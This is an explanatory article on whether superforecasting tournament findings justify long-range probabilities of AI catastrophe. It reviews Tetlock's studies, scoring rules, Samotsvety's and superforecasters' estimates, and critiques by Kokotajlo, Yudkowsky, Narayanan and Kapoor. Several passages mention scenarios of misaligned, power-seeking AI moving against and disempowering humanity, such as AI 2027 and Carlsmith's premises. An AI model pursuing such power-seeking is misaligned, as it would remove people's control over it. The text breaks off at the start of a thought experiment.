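# Critiques of citing superforecasting research in support of long-range AI risk estimates

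## What the forecasting tournaments measured

Superforecasting research, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, measures how accurately people can assign probabilities to world events. It mainly uses forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for the same precisely worded questions and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. Tetlock and his colleagues found that some people, whom they named superforecasters, are unusually accurate year after year. People who worry that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe this century often cite these findings when they estimate the probability of one. Critics object that the tournaments mostly tested forecasts over a few months, and that nobody can score a forecast about 2100 soon enough for the score to be useful. The strength of this objection depends on details of the research that people tend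 to leave out when they cite it.

### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock's first large study began in the 1980s and led to his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war between countries (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings were meant to add up to 10 (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). Some questions concerned events up to five years away. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, give examples from 1988, including whether apartheid would end without violence, whether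 a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev and whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf. The project ran for almost 20 years because the outcomes took time to become known.

The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, points out that in the book's main chart, plain extrapolation of past trends beat every group of human forecasters. Some experts did better than others, though, and their style of thinking explained much of the difference. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and try to extend it to every new case, and "foxes", who know many small things and improvise. The foxes forecast better and were less overconfident.

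The popular joke that experts forecast no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, which stand for someone who gives every outcome the same chance, has some truth to it but goes too far as a verdict on expertise. Mellers and colleagues write that the experts often struggled to beat chance, and Kokotajlo reports that many did worse than chance. The joke goes too far partly because an average over foxes and hedgehogs hides the difference between them. Readers also tend to misunderstand the comparison group in Tetlock's book, because he called its members "dilettantes", which sounds like laypeople. The consultancy Arb Research re-examined the book in a follow-up to its 2022 review of the evidence, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). It found that the dilettantes were experts with doctorates forecasting outside their own specialty, and that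 a "vast chasm" separated the experts from undergraduates. Knowing a lot about politics therefore did help, though narrow specialization added little more.

Tetlock has a reservation about the joke. The study had no prizes or public winners, and he had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part, so they had little reason to try hard. Tetlock and colleagues write that "what researchers find is often a function of how hard they look," and they looked harder in their next project.

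### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, began a four-year series of tournaments. Five university-based teams estimated probabilities for the same questions, using any method they liked. The Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year.

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two seasons, which began with 2,246 people recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. All had at least a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. They were mostly American and mostly male, with an average age of 36. The project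 paid those who answered at least 25 questions $150 for the first season and $250 for the second. Payment did not depend on accuracy, which was rewarded only with a place on a leader board.

IARPA chose the questions, not the researchers. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose a vote or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012. Another asked about a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China in 2012, and defined "significant" as at least 20 infected people and five casualties. Definitions like this make a question resolvable, meaning that anyone can tell at a stated date whether the answer was yes or no. The first two seasons had 199 questions, which stayed open for between two and 418 days, with an average of 102. Forecasters could revise their numbers as often as they wished until a question closed. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that reasonable answers to the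 questions lay between 10% and 90%.

### The Brier score and calibration

IARPA graded the teams with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

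Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a type of event happens nine times in ten. A forecaster who says 90% each time will average 0.09. One who says 99% will average about 0.098, because each miss now scores 0.98, which outweighs the small gains on the hits. The Good Judgment Project's papers use an older version that also counts the squared gap on the "no" side, so their scores run from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, these scores are exactly double, so a flat 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

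Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20%, about 20% happen. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who says "20%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. The Brier score also rewards resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to events that will happen and low probabilities to events that won't. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were better on both, and that resolution explained a large part of their lead. Calibration was good across the project as a whole, but when forecasters said "100%" during the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

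A forecaster's score on a single question is very weak evidence of skill. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at around 20%, roughly how often such events had happened in past four-month periods, and sensibly lowered their estimates as less time remained. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, where 2 is the worst possible score, while untrained people working alone scored 1.31. Only results from the other 198 questions could show that training people and putting them in teams was the better method.

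### What raised accuracy

The project was also an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone, in a team or in a prediction market. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability estimate. The most effective training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from how often an event had happened in similar past cases (the reference class), to average estimates when they had several, and to watch for habits such as overconfidence.

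After the first season the researchers took the five best performers from each of the twelve experimental conditions, 60 people or about the top 2%, and put them in five elite teams. These were the first superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues report how each group did in the second season on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Group, second season | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
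|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

(Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale; lower is better.)

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as people working alone were in its last week. The table also shows how much time matters, even within a few months. Untrained people working alone improved by 0.20 between the first week and the last, almost exactly their initial gap with the superforecasters.

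The superforecasters' skill lasted into their second season. As a group, they did not fall back toward the average, as lucky winners would have. Individuals did move in and out of the group, and by Kokotajlo's account of Tetlock's figures, roughly 70% kept their status from one year to the next. Mellers and colleagues also identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, and the best group continued to outperform the worst for the rest of the two years. People who did well on one region, question format or duration tended to do well on the others.

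The tournaments give less clear evidence of what forecasting skill consists of. Good forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness, but superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in the ordinary teams. They also had clever teammates and a flattering title, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that they do not know how ordinary forecasters would have done with the same encouragement.

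The same paper estimates how much each part of the project contributed. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10% of the project's advantage over its rivals. Training gave an improvement of about 10% over no training, and teams or markets gave about 10% over working alone. The algorithm that combined the forecasts had the largest effect, a 35% improvement over a plain average. These percentages can't be added together because their baselines differ. Overall, the project's best combined forecasts beat the simple average of an untrained control group by 60% and the rival teams by 40%.

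The largest single gain came from the algorithm that combined the forecasts. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then "extremized" the average by pushing it away from 50%. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a weighted average of 70% that becomes 90%. The idea is that if many people each arrive at 70% from different evidence, someone who had all of that evidence would be surer than any of them. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that in effect averages the forecasters' log odds (the logarithm of the chance for divided by the chance against) and multiplies the result by a constant fitted to data. A constant of about 2.6 turns 70% into 90%.

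Extremizing did not improve the forecasts of superforecaster teams, who had already pooled what they knew. According to the 2023 paper, it can also make forecasts much less accurate where a few enormous events dominate the record and the available history looks deceptively calm.

In that paper, the researchers also tried to explain why training, teamwork and elite teams improved forecasts. Forecasts can improve through less bias, more information or less noise, meaning random scatter in people's judgments. More than half of the improvement came from less noise. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to reduce bias and had expected the elite teams to find more information.

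### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The most quotable claim about the project is that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by about 30%. The columnist David Ignatius published a version of it in the Washington Post in November 2013. The following spring, The Washington Times (2014) said that average people could often predict better than experts with inside information.

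People usually cite a study by the IARPA program manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues as evidence that superforecasters outperform intelligence analysts. The study compared the Good Judgment Project's various methods with a prediction market on a classified network, using 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. Mandel notes in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) that only US government analysts could enter the market. The project's best algorithm was 34.7% more accurate than the market, but it drew on a pool that mixed regular forecasters with superforecasters, so the figure does not measure the accuracy of superforecasters alone.

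The 34.7% figure also doesn't separate the volunteers' skill from the effect of the algorithm that combined their forecasts. In their review for Arb Research, technicalities and colleagues point out that the project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when each group traded in its own prediction market. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. At least part of the 34.7% is therefore probably due to the algorithm, and nobody knows how the analysts would have scored if the same algorithm had been applied to their forecasts.

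Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, the company that carries on the project's work, accept most of this. They write that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and that imprecise wording on the company's own website added to the confusion. They offer an indirect comparison with a superforecaster-only market that the project ran a year later, which performed about as well as the algorithm that had beaten the analysts. This is suggestive, but the two comparisons used different questions in different years.

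The analysts may also have been a poor stand-in for domain experts. In a comment on the Arb review, Christian Ruhl observed that a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the price of the ruble. The review found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In the only study to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, which was unpublished at the time, the forecasters did about 3% better. The defensible version of the famous claim is that volunteers without classified information, whose forecasts were combined by a very good algorithm, outscored a prediction market of analysts who had it.

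### The validated range

All of these results come from questions with precise wording and a date by which the answer would be clear. Most resolved within one to six months, and few ran past a year. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, which draws on data from one of the competing teams, explains that the dates had to be near for IARPA to check the forecasts. There were hundreds of broadly similar questions about politics, conflict and economics, enough for luck to average out.

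Forecasters also got steady feedback, because the project recalculated their scores whenever a question closed. But Mellers and colleagues list the "long delay before feedback on most questions" among the features of the task that usually go with poor judgment. A three-month wait for feedback is already long by the standards of research on expertise.

The tournament questions were difficult, and Mellers and colleagues stress that good reference classes are scarce in geopolitics, where an event like the Syrian civil war happens only once. But the questions left out most tail risks, meaning possible events of very low probability and very large harm. If sensible answers lay between 10% and 90%, the tournament provided little evidence about who can tell a 1% danger from a 5% one. The Brier score is also poorly suited to measuring that skill. When the true frequency is 1%, a forecaster who says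 1% will average 0.0099 and one who says 5% will average 0.0115. Distinguishing so small a difference from luck would take roughly a hundred similar questions.

Together, these conditions define a validated range, meaning the kinds of question and the time horizons on which researchers have measured a forecaster's or a method's accuracy. For the Good Judgment Project, that range covers checkable political and economic events that were uncertain but not remote, mostly less than half a year away. The range has no sharp limit. Some questions ran for more than a year, and the 2005 study reached five years, by which point the experts' accuracy had fallen toward chance. The scores alone don't show whether a forecaster remains accurate outside the range.

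An AI catastrophe by 2100 meets almost none of these conditions. What, then, do the findings say about anyone's estimate of its probability?

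## How tournament findings are cited in arguments about AI risk

People who write about AI risk cite the tournaments in different ways. Some recommend the methods that good forecasters used, such as starting from a reference class or combining many people's estimates. Some mention a person's forecasting record when they present that person's views on AI, and some publish an estimate from a group of proven forecasters. Others cite the tournaments to justify putting a number on a hard question at all. The critics' complaint applies to some of these uses more than others. For example, a method might work on new kinds of question even if nobody's track record carries over to them.

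### The methods

Kokotajlo wrote his 2019 review for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop. He wanted the group to apply the lessons to its own forecasts, writing, "I think we should do our best to imitate these best-practices." Above all, he wanted people to use the "outside view" far more than comes naturally. By this he meant forecasting from a reference class and ignoring the details of the case, at least at first.

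In the full procedure, as he summarized Tetlock's advice, a forecaster first breaks the question into parts that are easier to estimate. For each part she starts from a reference class, then cautiously adjusts for what is special about the case. She looks for other people's perspectives, repeats the process until it stops helping, and combines the results.

The evidence for using reference classes came partly from the forecasters' own explanations. The Good Judgment Project asked people who had taken its training to tag each explanation with the principles they had used. Only one principle, the use of reference classes, was associated with significantly better forecasts. Kokotajlo suggested in a footnote that questions with a good reference class may simply be easier. If that explains the correlation, the finding gives little guidance on questions without a good reference class.

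Kokotajlo acknowledged the research's limits just before making his recommendation. The questions were mainly about geopolitical events a few years away at most, so the research "does not directly tell us anything about the predictability of the events" that AI Impacts studied. He recommended the methods anyway because they looked to him like general truth-finding skills, given that geopolitical questions are fairly varied and accuracy had carried over from one sort to another. That inference is reasonable, but he had no data on whether accuracy would also carry over to subjects outside geopolitics.

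### A person's record

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems greatly speed up AI research in 2027 and become superintelligent by early 2028. If the systems are misaligned, meaning their goals conflict with what people intended, they could move against humans as early as 2030.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, described his co-author Eli Lifland as "a superforecaster who is ranked first on RAND's Forecasting initiative". AI Futures Project's *About Us* also lists Lifland as first on the all-time leaderboard, but doesn't call him a superforecaster. Good Judgment, the company that awards the title, objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* to treating the word as "simply a synonym" for being good at forecasting,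 and excludes even the professional forecasters of Metaculus, a large public forecasting site. If Alexander's description rested on the leaderboard alone, he was using the word more loosely than Good Judgment does.

Kokotajlo's credential is instead *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of how AI might develop that he published in 2021. The team page describes it as having "held up well". Alexander wrote "He got it all right", then immediately qualified the claim. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as Kokotajlo had forecast. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he had expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he foresaw did not appear.

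As evidence about AI forecasting, this record has an advantage over a tournament score because it concerns AI itself and covers about five years, longer than almost any question in the Good Judgment Project. But it is a narrative, so it can't be given a Brier score, and readers have to judge how many misses a "basically reasonable" history may contain. It is also subject to selection, since people remember a scenario from 2021 because it came out well, and nobody counts the ones that didn't. A single success should raise one's opinion of the forecaster, but by less than success on a long series of scored questions would.

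Alexander acknowledged the scenario's limits, writing that the team had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time". He also explained that the scenario was faster than most of them expected, since Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 and other members had medians as late as the early 2030s. He suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. The AI Futures Project starts its role-playing exercises in April 2027, about two years after the scenario's publication, because that is the last point in the story that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction", and all the events that would amount to a catastrophe come later.

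Other people can easily drop such caveats when they repeat the credentials. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, introduced a podcast with the authors by saying they had relied on "extensive research, tabletop exercises, and their own forecasting acumen". Someone who reads only that introduction can't tell which questions their forecasting was tested on, or over how many months.

### A group's number

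Samotsvety, a small forecasting team that Lifland started with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere, became known for winning the CSET-Foretell tournament with a relative Brier score about twice as good as the next team's. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), Alexander called it a team of some of the world's best superforecasters. If tournaments exist to show whom to trust, he wrote, "the science has spoken, and the answer is 'these guys'." He was introducing a forecast about nuclear war in the following months, not one about AI. The group itself appealed to its record more mildly in a later nuclear forecast, offering readers a page of past results to help them decide "how much weight to give to our predictions".

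Six months after Alexander's post, Samotsvety (2022) published its forecasts on AI. Lifland had already cited the group in a review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He had expected "tons of skepticism" about AI risk from such forecasters, but nearly all of them gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, which shifted his view somewhat. Peter Wildeford, who read the review, and the FTX Foundation, then a large charitable funder, both asked for the group's forecasts. The main forecast was a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, provided no other catastrophe comes first.

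Lifland got the 25% from eleven people's estimates by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance for an event divided by the chance against it. For example, forecasts of 10% and 50% have odds of 1/9 and 1, and the geometric mean of those odds is 1/3, which is a probability of 25%. A plain average would be 30%. The individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%, and the odds for the highest were about 350 times those for the lowest.

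Lifland was open about several weaknesses. The team had recruited partly through social connections, which tilted it toward effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and worries a lot about AI. He therefore gave a separate figure of 14%, little more than half the headline number, for the five members who hadn't been highly engaged in the movement before joining the team. Only about five of the forecasters had any AI expertise, some may only have skimmed the main report they discussed, and he didn't have time to publish their reasons. In replies to readers, he asked them to treat the figures as a few data points among many. But he didn't address in his post whether success on short-range questions is much evidence of accuracy about 2100.

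Lifland also ranked the AI forecasts he would defer to. He put individuals with good judgment who had spent a great deal of time on AI risk first, naming the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. Samotsvety came second and a combined forecast from superforecasters third, though he admitted he was biased about that comparison. He gave little weight to Metaculus, where the estimate for a related question was only 2% to 2.5%, because he thought most people forecasting there had read too little about AI. This ranking may be right, but his argument for it is about who has studied the subject and doesn't rely on the tournament win.

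The most direct attempt to get superforecasters' views on AI risk began with a report by Carlsmith, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith splits the risk from power-seeking AI into six premises and asks how likely each one is if the earlier ones hold. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report, describing them as "people with a strong track record of making accurate predictions" without saying what kind of predictions. The reviewers first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, much as elite teams had in the tournament, and made their final forecasts in May 2023.

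| Premise, assuming the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build advanced AI that plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that people still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
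| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Overall estimate** | **5%** | **1%** |

(Superforecasters' figures are medians.)

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the next two. Their overall risk estimate also depends on how it is obtained. They gave 1% when asked directly, but multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2%. On separate questions, they put the chance of AGI (roughly, AI that matches people across the board) by 2070 at 40%, and the chance that out-of-control AGI would then cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6%. Together, these imply a risk of about 2.4%. The estimates don't contradict one another, because the definitions and dates differ and the product of the medians need not equal the median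 overall estimate. But people citing the superforecasters' view can choose between figures that differ by more than a factor of ten.

Carlsmith, who is worried about AI, asked forecasters with strong tournament records to check his risk estimate, and they gave a lower one of 1%. A critic of AI safety can cite that figure as easily as a worried person can cite Samotsvety's 25%, and both would be relying on the credibility forecasters earned in tournaments. Carlsmith remarked that superforecasters' record on longer-term questions is "less proven".

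### The habit of stating probabilities

In 2019, Tetlock appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement. The host, Robert Wiblin, said his listeners should care about Tetlock's work because they wanted to know what AI would be able to do at different times. Forecasting this was "exceedingly hard", he said, but Tetlock's lessons "give us as good a shot as possible of producing sensible estimates". Wiblin's claim is modest if it means that no better approach exists, and he qualified it somewhat by admitting the difficulty. He didn't mention in his introduction how near the tournaments' closing dates were.

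Tetlock gave a more substantial reason for using numbers in the same interview. Intelligent people often told him that nobody can assign probabilities to events such as Brexit or Greece leaving the eurozone, because each is unique. He suggested grouping these "allegedly unique events" together and checking whether people could forecast them. The tournament scores had shown that they could, so he concluded that the events were perhaps not so unique.

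The tournament results are good evidence against refusing on principle to estimate probabilities for events without an obvious precedent, and exempting AI by definition would be odd. But the forecasts could be checked because hundreds of the events had outcomes. Until its outcome is known, a probability for a unique event shows only that someone was willing to estimate it.

People also state probabilities of AI catastrophe without drawing on Tetlock's work. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post drew more than 110 million views and brought a specialist argument over "p(doom)", a nickname for the probability of AI catastrophe, to lawmakers and the general public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team,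 backed him. Hubinger wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026).

In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger offers a personal opinion, along with his judgment that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He doesn't appeal to a forecasting record, a reference class or a combined estimate. Readers may give his number weight because of his job, and a critic can object that nobody has tested his accuracy on such questions. But he takes nothing from the tournaments, so the charge of misusing superforecasting research doesn't apply to him, or to many of the other probabilities in public debate.

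### How the "outside view" got its good name

By 2021 Kokotajlo had come to regret part of his own advice. He asked people to "taboo" the terms "outside view" and "inside view", which meant dropping the words and naming the particular method they were using. From memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed what people, himself included, had been calling the outside view:

- taking the frequency of an event from a reference class
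- extending a trend, for instance in world economic output, to guess when AGI will arrive
- averaging several models, with weights chosen by intuition
- correcting for a bias, for instance by lengthening a forecast because one's friends all favor short ones
- deferring to a large group, such as surveyed experts or a market
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction
- starting from a "prior" that may be no more than a gut feeling

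Kokotajlo's lists of what people call the "outside view" and the "inside view" both include a model of AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra. He argued that "outside view" originally meant little more than using reference classes, and that the studies that gave the term its good reputation were about that method. People then applied the term to other practices, which gained a reputation those studies didn't support. Someone who adjusted an estimate by an arbitrary amount to offset a suspected bias could feel he was following the science, even though the research was about correcting biases with reference classes. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term still involved a reference class.

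His complaint applies to people on both sides of the AI debate. A skeptic can say "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" when they just feel that AI catastrophe is too strange to take seriously. Someone worried about AI can also use the term "outside view" to make a growth curve extended to an alarmingly early date seem more credible.

The argument is too sweeping in places. Tetlock's research gives some support to two other items on the list, trend extrapolation and combining forecasts, since both did well in it. However, the Good Judgment Project combined the forecasts of many people, which is different from one person averaging several models in her head. Distrust of weird-sounding claims and gut-feeling priors have no comparable support. The 20% is also a guess. One commenter had rarely encountered the problem, since people who mentioned an outside view to him usually made clear which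 kind they meant.

Kokotajlo also objected to how people combined the two views. Many seemed to think they should collect some outside views, add inside views only if they were experts, and weigh them all by intuition. A reader objected that this sounded close to Tetlock's advice to start with the outside view and then adjust. Kokotajlo answered that Tetlock tells everyone to adjust, not just experts, and has them break up the question first and repeat the exercise from several angles. Kokotajlo thought sorting methods into "outside" and "inside" before weighing them was probably no better than sorting them any other way, though it was still better than pure intuition because it made people think longer.

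Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, doubted that new vocabulary would help. He predicted that people would pick whatever reference class gave the answer they wanted and go on claiming the authority of superforecasters. He proposed that if a new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is making an analogy and shouldn't call it an outside view. He wrote that the experimental results come from "people drawing a new sample from the same bag as previous samples". His example was predicting how late you will be with this year's Christmas presents from how late you were in earlier years.

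Suppose someone wants the probability that advanced AI will destroy humanity and chooses "major new technologies" as the reference class. She lists 20, from the steam engine to the internet, none of which has destroyed humanity. A standard rule for estimating a frequency from few cases adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases, which gives 1/22, or about 4.5%. The technologies on her list differ greatly, but people operate all of them. The AI would make and carry out its own plans, and the worry about it depends on that difference. By Yudkowsky's test, she has an analogy, not a reference class, and the precision of the 4.5% comes from the number of technologies she happened to list.

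A pessimist who instead uses "less capable species that met a more capable one" as the reference class will get a much higher risk estimate, but those cases are just as poorly matched to the one being forecast. Someone who forecasts next year's price of computing power from decades of falling prices is using much more comparable cases. The superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed for his 2019 review expected that sort of question to be fairly easy and the appearance of new technologies to be very hard to predict.

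The test doesn't settle everything, because someone has to judge which differences matter. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool would put it on the list with the steam engine. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust the probabilities altogether because there is no suitable reference class.

One reply to Yudkowsky was that his distinction isn't "different in kind rather than degree". Even with the Christmas presents, someone has to decide that this year resembles earlier ones, and whether to count the past ten years or a whole lifetime, though these decisions are easier than those about AI. Tetlock's allegedly unique events fit this reply well, because the tournament questions didn't all belong to one obvious reference class either, and forecasters had to choose among many. They chose well enough to be accurate, which suggests that the freedom to choose doesn't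 always ruin a forecast. The problem may still be far worse for AI, as another commenter who defended outside views conceded.

That commenter also thought most intellectuals still use outside views too little. Causal stories are more satisfying to build than base rates and better show off their authors' knowledge. Tetlock's results suggest that people who rely on such stories alone often forecast badly, so even a mediocre reference class might be an improvement.

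He gave an example from AI. A few years earlier, people had argued that AI systems reached about the intelligence of an insect just as computers reached about the processing power of an insect's brain. They concluded that human-level AI should arrive along with human-level computing power, perhaps soon. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had already seen insect-like intelligence in machines in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had dated it to the 1970s, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had built a research program around it in the 1990s. Because clever people had formed this impression so often, he thought the latest instance deserved less trust than it got.

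Another reader replied that Bostrom's remark was probably a quip, and that Bostrom had been right to blame AI's early failures on weak computers. The first commenter partly agreed, but added that the old cases would count for less if someone carefully compared AI systems with real insects, because the new claim would then no longer resemble the earlier ones.

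## The case that AI risk probabilities have no track record behind them

Yudkowsky rejects most reference classes for AI and remains convinced that it could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) also argue that AI has too few comparable cases, but they conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no estimate, high or low, deserves much trust. Outside the AI safety and forecasting communities, their essay makes this argument most fully.

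If the two of them predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, they write, anyone would ask for their evidence before worrying. They think people forget to ask in the debate about AI because most probabilities rest on some established method, so a number sounds better founded than a word like "likely". But a number can also be just a guess. They know of only three things a forecaster can cite to persuade a skeptic that her number isn't a guess: how often similar things have happened, a model that she and the skeptic both trust, or her own good judgment.

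### Past frequencies and models

Most risk estimates come from past frequencies. A car insurer, for example, looks up how often similar drivers have crashed. The answer might shift by about 20% depending on which drivers count as similar, which is accurate enough for an insurer. Comparable cases are harder to choose for geopolitical events. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a state leaving an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

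Narayanan and Kapoor allow that reference classes may work for events like those on Tetlock's list, but they consider human extinction caused by AI far more unusual. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. In their view, none of these comparisons helps establish whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it. That is slightly overstated, since the history of species that met more capable ones is relevant to loss of control, though nobody could derive a percentage from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the difference between AI and other subjects is one of degree, so readers have to judge how loose a comparison can get before it stops supporting a number.

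A trusted model can substitute for past frequencies. In a story by Arthur Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect that night at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel inside one of six plaster busts and that everything except the jewel's location is predictable. Asteroid impacts are the closest real case. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and by relating size to frequency they can estimate how often much larger ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide.

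Nobody has anything similar for AI, where the main unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it. Some forecasters have estimated when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption much shakier than the ones about asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI. Carlsmith's six premises are also a sort of model. He multiplies their probabilities correctly, but each probability is somebody's judgment, which is how he and the superforecasters could follow the same steps and reach such different answers.

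A reader commenting on the essay raised a difficulty that the essay doesn't mention. Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact without considering attempts to deflect it, but an estimate of AI risk has to account for what people do, because people build AI. Every p(doom) therefore depends on an assumption, usually unstated, about how much safety work will be done. Two people with different numbers may agree about the technology and disagree only about how hard others will try to make it safe.

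### A record earned on other questions

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster who relies on judgment still needs past cases or a theory to judge from, and only avoids explaining how she used them. In effect, she asks people to trust her because of her record. They also point out that in the XPT, a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100 on the probability of human extinction from AI. Disagreement on that scale doesn't prove that everyone is guessing, since one of them could be right, but a government would need some way to tell which forecasters to trust.

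Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure how well forecasters estimate the risk of extinction from AI, because such an event resembles nothing they have been scored on, is presumably rare, and lies far in the future. To illustrate the lack of resemblance, they imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. People wouldn't change their minds about aliens, because forecasting elections is too different a task. The example shows that a record isn't enough by itself, but it leaves open whether a record should count for something when the forecaster also gives reasons, as many people who forecast AI risk do.

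The most common objection to these estimates is that 2100 is too far away, but according to the essay, this is the easiest of the three obstacles to overcome. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers, might overcome it, though the essay adds that the other two obstacles would remain.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most original argument is that no scoring rule penalizes large overestimates of the probability of very rare events enough for anyone to notice them. Suppose forecaster A gives AI extinction a 1% chance, forecaster B gives it one in a million, and A has the better record. A may have earned that record by being slightly more accurate about everyday events, while overestimating the chance of very rare ones by a factor of thousands.

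### Forecasters F and G

They support the claim with a thought experiment that uses both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance scores about −0.1, one who gave it 1% scores about −4.6, and one who gave it 0% scores minus infinity.

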